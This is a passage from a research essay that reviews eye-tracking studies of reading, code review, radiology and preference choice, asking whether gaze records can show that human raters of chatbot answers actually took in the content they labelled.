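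These differences are also small. The standard deviation of the number of moves was 0.97, so the gap of 0.14 between the groups is about a seventh of a standard deviation. If the distributions are roughly normal and we took one trial at random from each group, the trial from the group that disagreed would have more moves only about 54% of the time, which is far too close to chance for judging a single label. The p-values may also be too low, because each participant supplied ten labels and the tests treat the observations as independent.

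Coverage didn't distinguish raters who agreed from raters who disagreed. This result matters most for checking labels, because coverage is the obvious measure of whether a rater read the answers. How much we can conclude about coverage from this depends on how well agreement identifies well-founded labels.

### Why agreement is a weak test

Agreement among the participants was low. De Langis and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

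$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Two raters who choose between two answers at random disagree half the time, so the expected disagreement, $D_e$, is about 0.5. The researchers found an alpha of 0.25, so the observed disagreement, $D_o$, was about 0.375 and two raters chose the same answer about 62% of the time. The participants' labels matched the dataset's original labels at a similar rate, 59%.

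We can use a simple model to estimate how much chance agreement this leaves. Suppose that for any pair of answers, half of the raters see which one is better and the other half guess. Two randomly chosen raters will both see the better answer in a quarter of cases, and then they always agree. In the other three quarters, at least one is guessing, and they agree half the time. Total agreement is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, which gives the alpha of 0.25. In 60% of these agreements (0.375 out of 0.625), at least one rater was guessing.

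In the same model, raters who saw the better answer supply 60% of the labels where two raters agree and 33% of the labels where they disagree. If their coverage were 20 percentage points higher than that of the guessers, the difference in coverage between agreement and disagreement would be only 27% of that, or about 5 points. De Langis and colleagues found a difference of about 1 point. This is evidence against a large gap in coverage between raters who see the better answer and raters who guess, but a gap of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

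Guessing is easier to detect than a shared bias, because it produces disagreement. If three raters all prefer the longer answer, they will agree on every pair where length differs, whether or not any of them read to the end. Two careful raters may also disagree because one cares more about brevity and the other about detail. The participants in this study also picked a reason for each choice from a short list, and the relation between their reasons and their agreement fell just short of significance.

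Research on machine translation provides a clear example of agreement without access to the content. In *How do Humans Evaluate Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Abdelali and colleagues (2015) tracked the eye movements of 20 people as they scored Spanish-to-English translations from 0 to 100. Ten were bilingual and ten didn't know Spanish. Each person gave 60 scores, 20 with only the Spanish original for comparison, 20 with only a human English translation, and 20 with both.

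When only the Spanish original was available, the raters who didn't know Spanish couldn't properly check whether a translation was accurate. Some of them said afterwards that they had mostly judged how readable it was. Their scores for the same translation were still slightly closer together than the bilinguals' scores, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points against 16.2. The difference is small and the researchers report no significance test for it, but it gives no sign that being unable to read the original made raters agree less.

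A check based on dwell time would have counted raters who didn't know Spanish as reading the Spanish source. When that source was the only text they had for comparison, they spent 82% of their viewing time on it and the sentences around it. They still spent 63% of their time there when a human translation into English was also on the screen. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that they were looking for names, numbers and dates, which would be a sensible but limited use of the text.

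Extra material for checking an answer can leave less attention for the answer itself. In the same study, evaluators spent only 7% to 26% of their viewing time on the translation they were scoring, depending on the group and the task. The researchers estimated this at 4.4 or 4.5 seconds when there was one text to compare the translation with and 2.9 seconds when there were two.

Guzmán and colleagues recommend evaluators who know only English, partly because these evaluators were more consistent. They also took longer and spent more of their time on the translation. This doesn't show that longer looking led to better scores, because the groups also differed in what they could understand, and consistent scores can still be inaccurate. Everyone did the three tasks in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison between tasks.

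Later researchers tried to predict people's scores from their gaze. In *Eyes don't lie* (2016), Sajjad, Guzmán and colleagues did this for translations, reasoning that good ones take less time to read. *Eyes are the Windows to the Soul* (2018) did it for 20 people who rated the organisation and coherence of texts. Even perfect predictions would not show whether people scored carefully, since a careless score can be as predictable as a careful one. The 2018 project usefully screened candidates before the experiment. They had to read passages, answer comprehension questions and rate the passages, and they failed if they got both questions wrong or mistook a good passage for a bad one.

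### Reading the criteria

An eye tracker can record whether raters look at the criteria they are supposed to judge by. Research on essay marking has done this with rubrics, which are tables that describe what earns each score. *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* (Ballard, 2017) describes a 2015 study in which Winke and Lim tracked the eyes of nine raters as they scored 40 essays. The rubric had five columns: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). Raters looked most at organisation and least at mechanics, which were also the categories they agreed about most and least. Those who agreed most with each other also divided their attention among the columns in similar ways.

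This is one of the few results in which gaze was associated with a measure of label quality, but it rests on only five columns. Differences between the columns could also explain it. Those on the right had less text and were worth fewer points, so raters had less reason to care about them. Quality was again measured by agreement.

Ballard removed some of these differences. She made every column worth 20 points and created a second rubric with the columns in reverse order. She trained 31 students without rating experience. They scored 20 essays with one version of the rubric and rescored them with the other about five weeks later. The essays were on paper, so the tracker recorded only how raters used the rubric.

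A column's position affected how much raters looked at it. Raters who began with the reversed rubric spent an average of 6.5 seconds on mechanics when it was the first column and 3.2 seconds when it was last. Practice may explain part of this drop, since these raters also looked less at most other columns in the second round. But among raters who began with the normal order, average time on mechanics rose from 4.8 to 6.7 seconds when the column moved to the front, although that change was not significant. Position also affected how severely raters scored a column.

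Raters sometimes scored a category without looking at its column. In one group's first session, this happened for about two of the 20 essays in each category. Raters skipped the content column more often when it was at the right-hand edge, and the same was true of the mechanics column.

The raters may have remembered the criteria from their training, so this was not necessarily careless. When Ballard asked them to fill in a blank rubric from memory, they generally remembered mechanics best. Similarly, a preference rater who never looks at the labelling instructions may know them by heart or may have forgotten them.

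A rater's professional background may also affect how they read. In *Assessment of L2 student writing* (2018), five teachers of composition and five teachers of English as a second language rated one essay by a student whose first language wasn't English. The two groups read it differently and focused on different features. The result is preliminary, since the study had only ten raters and one essay, but it fits the common experience that experts look for what they know how to judge. A check that compared each rater's gaze with one model of careful reading could reject a competent rater whose background leads them to read differently.

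### Checking code that a model wrote

Code review is a useful comparison because a fault in a program has a definite location, like a decisive span, and researchers can check whether a reviewer found it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Chandrika, Amudha and Sudarsan that found a correlation between the time reviewers spent looking at faulty code and the number of bugs they found. Looking longer may have helped the reviewers find the bugs, or noticing a bug may have kept their eyes on it. Which explanation is right hardly matters for checking labels, as long as people who miss the fault look at it less.

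More looking doesn't always go with better judgments, however. Tomanek and colleagues found that students made an average of 4.9 fixations on the simplest phrases and 25.4 on the most complex ones. Among students who had the whole article, the error rate also rose with complexity, from 7.5% to 22.4%. The complex phrases were longer and harder, so they led to both more looking and more mistakes. Dwell time is therefore informative only when we compare people who read the same text.

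Khojah and colleagues compared readings of the same text. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines each. Labels said that a language model had generated some of the passages, though people had written all of the original code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

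Participants looked longer at passages with the label, mainly when the code was complex. The increase was about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33%) on a complicated six-line passage. Their average saccade length hardly changed. The researchers treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time without reading more thoroughly, although many of them said they had reviewed the labelled code more carefully.

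This conclusion depends heavily on saccade length. Reading a function line by line produces saccades of the same length whether a reviewer does it once or twice, but most people would consider two readings more thorough. The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used it, some by comparing it with the code piece by piece, so part of the extra time may come from the prompt rather than from suspicion of the model.

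Counting the faults that participants found could have settled this. Khojah and colleagues had inserted faults into all four files, but only to make the task realistic, and they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. So we don't know whether the extra 15 seconds helped anyone notice an error.

Other research suggests that extra scrutiny might help. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) reports that developers working on such code tended to look back and forth between the code and its comments, which is a reasonable way to check whether a program matches its description. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that developers who didn't know a language model was involved were more likely to overlook flaws in the logic. It also cites research in which students with little confidence in their abilities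 were more easily misled by AI output and worse at catching their own mistakes.

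## Looking at text without taking it in

A rater's eyes may reach the decisive span while their mind is elsewhere. Most people have got to the bottom of a page and realised they couldn't say what was on it. Psychologists call this mind wandering or mindless reading. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that it happens 20 to 40% of the time. A rater judging their eightieth pair of answers that day is unlikely to do much better.

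A rater can also pay full attention to a sentence and misunderstand it. Researchers have found only faint traces of both failures in eye movements. If the traces were clear, a gaze record could show that a rater took the content in.

### Reading with the mind elsewhere

In 2010, Erik Reichle, Andrew Reineberg and Jonathan Schooler had four students read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* on a screen, in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. Every few minutes the computer interrupted to ask whether their minds had wandered. The students said yes about 9% of the time, 53 times in all. They also pressed a key whenever they noticed this themselves.

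Fixations were longer during lapses than during normal reading, and the difference appeared in averages over the minute or two before a lapse was discovered. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones because rare words take longer to recognise, but this effect shrank in the half-minute before discovery. The effect is a promising marker because its size reflects how closely looking is tied to word recognition, though four students are too few to show how well the pattern holds for readers in general.

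Steindorf and Rummel (2019), in *Do your eyes give you away?*, ran a much larger test. They first reviewed five earlier experiments, including the one with four students, and found that the results often conflicted. One experiment found fewer fixations during mind wandering, another found more, and the other three found no reliable difference.

They then recorded 122 people reading two chapters by the neurologist Oliver Sacks in German, and analysed the 107 with usable data. When a participant's eyes moved from any of ten target sentences to the next sentence, the computer prompted them to report what they had been thinking about. Everyone reported on the same ten sentences, so differences between passages couldn't distort the comparison.

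Three of the six measures were associated with thinking about something else: the time spent on the sentence, the number of fixations, and the length of the first fixation on each word. Blinks and two kinds of regression were not. The differences were small. When participants were thinking about something else, they spent 9.9 seconds on a sentence rather than 9.5, and their first fixations lasted 206 milliseconds rather than 198, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random sentence read mindlessly would have longer first fixations than a random sentence read attentively about 56% of the time.

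Half of the target sentences contained a rare word, such as the German for "Hanukkah", and half a common one, such as "brain". Participants looked at the rare words longer and more often than the common ones. Both differences shrank when their minds wandered, but only the change in the number of fixations was statistically reliable. This result partly supports the most promising marker from 2010.

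Steindorf and Rummel also told some participants to expect a hard comprehension test and the others an easy one. The participants believed this, but those who expected a hard test reported just as much mind wandering. A warning might work better on paid raters, who have more at stake, but telling them that someone will check their work may still not be enough to keep their minds on it.

### Markers that hold up and markers that conflict

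Mézière and colleagues pooled 16 datasets from 23 articles, including the one from Steindorf and Rummel. They calculated an effect size for each of 11 measures. In most cases, this was the difference, in standard deviations, between mind wandering and attentive reading. The table compares the main results and gives the direction of each difference in words.

| Measure during mind wandering | Test with 107 readers | Pooled effect size | Datasets pooled |
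|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words skipped | Not tested | Higher, 0.24 | 7 |
| Fixations per word | No difference on target words | Fewer, 0.90 | 4 |
| Fixations per sentence or passage | More | No difference, 0.01 | 6 |
| Average fixation duration | Not tested | Longer but uncertain, 0.41 | 6 |
| First fixation on a word | Longer | Longer but uncertain, 0.10 | 6 |
| Time on the sentence or passage | Longer | Longer but uncertain, 0.23 | 3 |
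| Regressions to earlier words | No difference | More but uncertain, 0.15 | 5 |
| Blinks | No difference | No difference, 0.01 | 7 |

Only the pooled effects in the top two rows are statistically reliable, and the larger one is doubtful. Two of the four datasets behind the 0.90 come from experiments with children. Experts used plots of the children's eye movements to decide when their minds had wandered, and nobody asked the children what they were thinking. Gaze therefore helped define the lapses it was meant to detect. The same two datasets are among the seven behind the figure for skipping.

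For skipping, an effect of 0.24 corresponds to a rise from, for example, 40% of words to 52%. That rise would be easy to see in an average over many readers, but it means little in a single record, since the careful reader of the bleach sentence skipped 54% of the words.

In a further analysis of 56 Finnish readers, Mézière and colleagues found that when readers' minds wandered, word length and frequency had less influence on which words they skipped. Readers whose minds were wandering were also less likely to go back to a long word after skipping it. Like the results for fixation times, this suggests that the most useful sign of inattention is eye movements that no longer respond normally to the words.

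Software can combine many such measures to detect mind wandering. The classifiers that Mézière and colleagues cite did so with accuracies of 59 to 74%. That is better than chance, but if minds wander 30% of the time, a program that always labels readers attentive is right 70% of the time.

The timescale is a bigger obstacle for preference labels. Most researchers average eye movements over a whole passage or several seconds, sometimes up to two minutes. In the invented record, the fixations on the bleach sentence add up to less than two seconds. Estimating how strongly word frequency affects a reader takes many fixations on rare and common words, and a 13-word sentence is too short to provide them. Such a marker might show that a rater was often inattentive during a session, but not whether the rater's attention lapsed at "add some bleach".

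A 2012 experiment by Daniel Schad, Antje Nuthmann and Ralf Engbert came closer to the rater's task. They gave 30 students 50 stories containing errors that ranged from faulty words to gibberish. They treated an overlooked error as a sign of mindless reading, so they didn't have to rely on students' reports of their own thoughts. Word length and frequency had less influence on fixation times in the text just before an overlooked error.

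The same researchers proposed that attention can fail at different levels. A reader may stop recognising words properly, or may recognise every word but not work out what the sentence means. In the second case, the eyes might still respond normally to rare words. A rater in this state could recognise the words "bleach" and "vinegar" without noticing that the answer recommends mixing them.

### Predicting whether a reader will answer correctly

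To find out whether gaze also reveals misunderstanding, researchers need many recordings of people who are tested straight after reading a text. OneStop is the largest such collection. It contains the eye movements of 360 adult native speakers of English, recorded 1,000 times a second as they read news articles from the *Guardian*. After each paragraph, which averaged 109 words, they answered one multiple-choice question and couldn't go back to the text. Half of them saw the question before they read the paragraph, while the other half read without knowing it, which is closer to a rater's position. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) presents models that predict from gaze which group a reader was in.

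Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. One wrong answer reflects a misunderstanding of the relevant information, one draws on a different part of the paragraph, and one has no basis in the text. Readers who hadn't seen the question before reading chose the correct answer 81.2% of the time. In 1,000 of their 1,828 errors, they chose the answer that reflects a misunderstanding. In many of these cases, the reader had presumably read the relevant words and misunderstood them, although this answer may also be the most tempting guess.

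Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, used these recordings to predict whether one person would answer one question correctly. Earlier researchers had mostly predicted total scores over several questions, which are less informative about any single reading. Predicting a single answer is closer to checking a label, because it concerns one person and one text.

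Their models combine gaze data with RoBERTa, a language model that represents each word as a long list of numbers. In one version, how the reader looked at a word shifts that word's numbers up or down, so the model can give some words more weight than others. For comparison, the researchers also trained RoBERTa on the paragraph and question alone. This text-only model has no information about the reader, but it can learn that some questions are harder than others.

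The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 50%. For readers who hadn't seen the question, the text-only model reached 58.7% and the best model with gaze 59.2%. A simple model that used only reading speed and average gaze measures reached 52.2%. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing therefore came from predicting which questions were hard.

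### How much the text explains

*EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for such models, with six datasets and seven prediction tasks. Its main measure for comprehension is AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

On OneStop, EyeBench reports 0.629 for the best model with gaze and 0.611 for the text-only model. Reading speed alone scored 0.496, no better than guessing. People who took longer per word were no more or less likely to answer correctly, which weakens the case for checks based on time.

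The text-only model does well only on texts that were in its training data along with other readers' answers. In EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* results, which cover passages from a practice version of an American college entrance test, it scored 0.671 for new readers of familiar texts and 0.437 for new texts. EyeBench's *PoTeC RC* results, which cover German textbook passages, show the same pattern, with scores of 0.625 and 0.482. The model loses its advantage when it can't draw on other people's answers to the same question.

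Labelling projects usually resemble the harder setting, because raters keep seeing new answers and only a few people judge each pair. Gaze helps a little there. The best models with gaze reached 0.559 on new texts in both of these datasets, but that figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing the best of many models after seeing the results.

*LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller model that could run on a phone or laptop. The model uses the position, duration and pupil size for each fixation in sequence, along with the length and frequency of the word the reader was looking at. On OneStop it scored 0.554 for new readers, 0.529 for new texts and 0.520 when both were new. An older model that used only gaze scored between 0.496 and 0.510.

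Some of this improvement may also come from the text. Adding word length and frequency raised the score by 3.3 percentage points for new readers of familiar texts, but by only 0.9 points for new texts, perhaps because the pattern of word lengths and frequencies helps the model recognise a passage and so learn how often earlier readers went wrong on it. Without these additions, the model scored about 0.52 when only the readers or only the texts were new, and 0.481 when both were.

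### What these scores mean for one label

Suppose that 1,000 people answer a question each, and 188 of them get it wrong, as in OneStop. A checker can afford to look again at the 100 answers that a model considers most doubtful. If the model's scores for correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, we can work out roughly how many of those 100 would really be wrong:

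| Information used | AUROC | Wrong answers among the 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.500 | 19 |
| Gaze with word length and frequency | 0.542 | 23 |
| Text and question without gaze | 0.611 | 31 |
| Text, question and gaze | 0.629 | 33 |

The 0.542 is the overall score, across all three settings, of the small model that Lee and colleagues built. Even the best model missed 155 of the 188 wrong answers, and two thirds of the readers it flagged had answered correctly. Adding gaze data to the text caught two more wrong answers.

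The text-only model's score of 31 also overstates its usefulness for checking labels. A model that recognises hard questions flags everyone who answers them, but a check on labels has to distinguish a rater who understood a pair from one who read the same pair and didn't understand it. Gaze could in principle do this, but in these results it does so only slightly better than chance.

### Weak models, limited data or too little information

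Shubi and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the poor results but don't settle on one. The models may be making bad use of gaze, the data may be too limited, or eye movements may not reflect comprehension in enough detail.

Weak models are probably not the whole explanation. A model that scored 0.497 on comprehension in OneStop scored 0.834 on the EyeBench task of identifying readers with dyslexia, so models of this kind can extract information from gaze when there is plenty of it. But dyslexia affects reading throughout a text, while a misunderstanding may concern a single sentence. Better models could still find something the present ones miss.

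OneStop is large, but fewer than a fifth of the answers are wrong, so there are relatively few failures to train a model on. Readers also couldn't look back at the text, so some who understood it may have answered wrongly because they forgot it. Lucky guesses are a smaller problem. If readers who didn't know the answer picked one of the four at random, about 8% of the correct answers were guesses, and a perfect detector of understanding would still reach an AUROC of about 0.96.

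Gaze itself probably carries too little information about a single question. Understanding doesn't always require another look, since readers can reprocess something from memory, according to *Going Deep and Far*. And a rater who does look back at "vinegar" may have just recognised the danger, or may have lost track of the sentence.

Results are more encouraging when researchers predict how well someone understands texts in general. Mézière, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension*, recorded 62 adults reading nine passages of fiction. Eye movements helped predict how well people recalled stories, even when the recordings came from passages read without a recall task. Averaging over whole passages removes much of the chance variation that makes a single reading hard to interpret.

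But the same researchers note that the best measures have varied between comprehension tests. In one experiment they review, readers who made more regressions understood more, while another, with three larger datasets, found no such link. In a third, from 2014, a model predicted correct answers with 79 to 89% accuracy when readers had the questions before or alongside the text, but only 49% when they got them afterwards. Someone who knows the question presumably looks for the answer, and their eye movements show whether they found it, but a rater usually has no such question in mind.

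### Experts who look and miss

Radiologists face a similar problem, and they can study it more easily because a missed tumour has a definite place on the image. From the 1970s on, the radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine recorded the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. They divided the misses into three kinds:

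- **Search errors:** the gaze never came close to the nodule.
- **Recognition errors:** the gaze reached the nodule but stayed only briefly, so the radiologist presumably saw nothing suspicious.
- **Decision errors:** the gaze stayed for longer, so the radiologist presumably noticed something and decided that it was harmless.

In a small experiment they published with Dennis Carmody in 1978, 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed.

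A rater can miss the danger in the bleach sentence in the same three ways: by never reaching the sentence, by looking at it without noticing the problem, or by stopping at it and deciding that the advice is fine. A gaze record directly shows only whether the rater reached the sentence. To separate recognition errors from decision errors, researchers use a cut-off in dwell time, often about a second, and assume that people who look for longer have noticed something. That assumption is in doubt when we use dwell time to check a label.

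In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe showed that people can look directly at something without noticing it. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in chest CT scans, which consist of many thin slices that the viewer scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, though they saw it easily when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

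The gorilla is an extreme case, because the radiologists were searching for small round spots and had no reason to expect one. Raters are supposed to judge everything in an answer, and reading a sentence is different from scanning an image for one kind of object. But raters also look for particular things, so someone comparing how clearly two answers set out their steps may fail to notice a dangerous step. Even people asked to find errors can miss most of them, as the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues did when answers sounded authoritative.

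### How much a fixation proves

How strongly a fixation suggests that someone took in the content depends heavily on what they were looking for. After reading a paragraph in OneStop, people answered about four in five questions correctly, including a few lucky guesses. If the four radiologists who reported the gorilla also looked at it, only four of the 16 who looked at it noticed it. Raters probably fall between these two cases, and closer to the OneStop readers when the decisive span is the kind of thing they are checking for.

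A fixation on the bleach sentence is good evidence that the rater had the chance to take it in, but weaker evidence that they did. The finer details of the eye movements add little evidence.

Telling people what to look for may help more than analysing their gaze in greater detail. In OneStop, readers who saw the question beforehand answered correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who didn't, or almost a third fewer errors. Raters instructed to check each answer for dangerous advice still wouldn't know where it is, but they might be more likely to notice what is wrong with the bleach sentence when they look at it.

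## How gaze and choice influence each other

People tend to look longer at the option they choose, and preference raters are no exception: de Langis and colleagues found more re-reading of chosen answers than of rejected ones. Suppose a rater spends longer on answer A, the limescale answer with the numbered steps, and then marks it as better. There are three possible reasons:

- Looking at A made it more attractive.
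- The rater already preferred A, and the preference drew their eyes to it.
- The rater had finished deciding and looked at A once more before pressing the key.

In the first case, the label partly reflects where the rater's eyes happened to go. In the second and third, the extra looking time results from the choice, so it can't show what the choice was based on.

### The gaze cascade

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, showed people two faces side by side and asked them to press a key to choose the more attractive one. Other people had given the two faces almost equal ratings. For each moment before the key press, the researchers calculated how often, across all trials, people were looking at the face they went on to choose. The proportion started at about half and rose to 83% by the key press. The researchers called this rise the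 gaze cascade.

The climb was smaller when one face was clearly more attractive, and when people had to pick the rounder or the less attractive face. It was largest for pairs of unfamiliar abstract shapes. Each of these tasks had only five participants, so the differences between them are less certain than the cascade itself, which many later experiments have reproduced.

Shimojo and colleagues explained the cascade as a feedback loop, in which looking at a face increases liking and liking it makes people look at it again, until the preference is strong enough to produce a choice. To test whether looking increases liking, they controlled how long people saw each face. The two faces alternated several times before people chose, with one shown for 900 milliseconds each time and the other for 300.

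| What people did | Question | Alternations | Chose the face shown longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked left and right to follow the faces | More attractive? | 2 | 51.2% |
| Looked left and right to follow the faces | More attractive? | 6 | 59.0% |
| Looked left and right to follow the faces | More attractive? | 12 | 59.2% |
| Looked up and down to follow the faces | More attractive? | 6 | 60.2% |
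| Watched both faces appear in the center | More attractive? | 6 | 45.8% |
| Kept looking at the center while faces appeared to the sides | More attractive? | 6 | 49.8% |
| Looked left and right to follow the faces | Rounder? | 6 | 51.8% |

Only the three results near 60% are reliably above chance. Longer exposure had no clear effect unless people moved their eyes to the faces, so the researchers credit gaze rather than exposure. But each of the last three conditions had only ten people, so the researchers could have missed a small effect of exposure. They had also matched the faces on each person's own ratings, which left little else to base a choice on. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has much more to base a choice on when one of them recommends making poisonous gas.

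### A model in which looking adds weight

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, turned the idea that looking influences choice into a mathematical model, the attentional drift-diffusion model. It describes a choice between two snacks as a running tally, $V$, of how much better the left one seems. The tally starts at 0. The person chooses the left snack if it reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. It changes every millisecond, and the direction depends on where the person is looking:

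$$\text{looking left:}\quad V_t = V_{t-1} + d\,(r_L - \theta r_R) + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\text{looking right:}\quad V_t = V_{t-1} - d\,(r_R - \theta r_L) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_L$ and $r_R$ are the person's earlier ratings of the two snacks, in points on a scale. The discount factor $\theta$ is the fraction of its value that a snack keeps while the person looks at the other one. At $\theta = 1$, gaze makes no difference, and at $\theta = 0$, the snack the person isn't looking at has no effect on the tally. The constant $d$ sets how much the tally, which has no unit, moves per rating point per millisecond. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is random noise with an average of zero.

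Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of 39 students who had not eaten for three hours. The best fit had $d = 0.0002$, $\theta = 0.3$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond. Suppose the left snack has a rating of 5 and the right one a rating of 4. Leaving out $d$ and the noise, the pull on the tally is:

- while looking at the better snack, $5 - 0.3 \times 4 = 3.8$ towards the better snack
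- while looking at the worse snack, $4 - 0.3 \times 5 = 2.5$ towards the worse snack

If the person looks at both snacks equally, the net drift is $0.5 \times 3.8 - 0.5 \times 2.5 = 0.65$, which favours the better snack. If they look at the worse one 70% of the time, the drift is $0.3 \times 3.8 - 0.7 \times 2.5 = -0.61$, which favours the worse one. The direction reverses once the worse snack gets just over 60% of the looking time.

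Noise keeps the outcome uncertain. Multiplied by $d$, a drift of 0.65 moves the tally by only 0.13 in a second, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.63 in either direction. If we treat the division of looking time as steady, then with the fitted values, the probability of choosing the better snack is the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the net drift. This probability is 66% with equal looking and 35% with 70% of the time on the worse snack. With $\theta = 1$, the drift is always 5 − 4 = 1 and the probability is 73%, exactly what Bradley-Terry gives for two scores that differ by 1. Reward models therefore share this version's assumption that where people look has no effect on what they choose.

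The students' eye movements gave some support to the idea that looking influences choice. Their first look went to the better snack no more often than chance, and a higher rating didn't reliably make them look at a snack for longer. Both results would be surprising if liking strongly guided their eyes. They did look slightly longer at a snack the more its rating exceeded the other's, by about 11 milliseconds per point. Krajbich and colleagues say that their data alone can't establish that looking affects choice.

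### Eyes that move after the decision

Sixteen years later, Krajbich co-wrote one of the most serious challenges to the model, *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026). The paper reanalysed data from six studies of snack choices to test two of the model's predictions.

One prediction is that the last look matters more when both snacks are attractive, because a snack with a high rating loses more when the person looks away. With ratings of 9 and 8, the pull is 6.6 toward the better snack while the person looks at it and 5.3 toward the worse one while they look at that, compared with 3.8 and 2.5 in the example above. But in the four datasets that allowed the test, the link between the last look and the choice either stayed the same or weakened as the overall rating rose.

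The other prediction concerns people who choose the snack they had rated lower. According to the model, they probably chose it because they had looked at it for a long time, so its lead in looking time over the other snack should be larger than when people choose the snack they rated higher. Zylberberg and colleagues found no such difference in any dataset.

They then built a model in which gaze has no influence on the decision. After deciding, the person looks at the chosen snack and presses the key. The eyes are usually faster than the hand, so they tend to be on the chosen snack by the time the key is pressed. On each trial, the gaze moves to that snack in a single jump, but the time between the jump and the key press varies. Averaging many trials produces a smooth curve like the gaze cascade, even though the gaze doesn't shift gradually on any individual trial.

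This model also implies that people should look at the chosen snack even more just after pressing the key, because some jumps come late. Most participants did so in the 200 milliseconds after the key press, when looking could no longer affect their answer.

The new model underestimates how strongly looking time predicts choice. It also doesn't explain why, on trials with two or three looks in total, people were more likely to choose the first snack if their first look at it was long, even though they presumably hadn't decided yet. And it requires a rather long delay between the decision and the eye movement. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that the link between gaze and choice probably arises both before and after the decision, but a model that combined the two also failed to reproduce some of the results.

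The wording of the question also affects where people look. When people have to pick the option they want to reject, they look more at the one they like less. Sepulveda and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, argue that looking at an option strengthens the evidence relevant to the task, not the option's value. Zylberberg and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that people look at whatever they are about to select. Under either explanation, a long look at an answer doesn't mean that the rater likes it. A rater asked to mark the more harmful of two answers may well look longest at the harmful one.

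### Experiments that try to steer the choice

The best way to test whether looking affects choice is to change where people look, but *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) instead changed when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers on the screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer secretly chose one at random as the target. It asked for a decision once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250. Participants chose the target 58.2% of the time in one experiment and 55.4% in another, and in the first they didn't notice any connection with their gaze.

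In 2018, Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley pointed out a problem with the analysis. If participants hadn't looked at the answers for the required times within three seconds, the computer asked for a decision anyway, and Pärnamets and colleagues left these trials out of their main results. People who already favour the other answer may barely glance at the target, so excluding these trials removes many in which they would have rejected it.

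An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose gaze has no effect, and in 100 trials people favour the target 50 times and the other answer 50 times. Time runs out in 2 of the trials where they favour the target and 15 of the trials where they favour the other answer. Excluding these leaves 83 trials, and people choose the target in 48 of them, or 58%, the same as in the original result. Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment, and the effect on moral decisions disappeared when they included the trials that had run out of time. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect remained when they included such trials.

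Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had found the questions too one-sided. They repeated the experiment with 56 students, using moral questions that had split a similar group roughly in half. The students chose the target 62.7% of the time when they met the required looking times, 20.2% when time ran out, and 52.3% across all the moral questions. The overall figure was reliably above half in a simple test, but only marginally so in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from leaving out the trials in which time ran out.

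Even an effect that survived every check would not establish that looking at an option makes people choose it, because these experiments did not control where people looked. A participant may look at "sometimes justifiable" because they are leaning that way at that moment, and a prompt to answer then would record that leaning. The timing of the prompt would affect the answer even if the participant's gaze only reflected the leaning and did not cause it.

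*The Power of Attention*, a 2018 paper, came closer to controlling where people looked. In its second experiment, 100 people saw the options one at a time, in sequences that copied the eye movements of people who had chosen freely. The option they saw last predicted their choice, but guided looking accounted for at most 11.3% of the link between attention and choice, and changed only 1.2% of choices overall.

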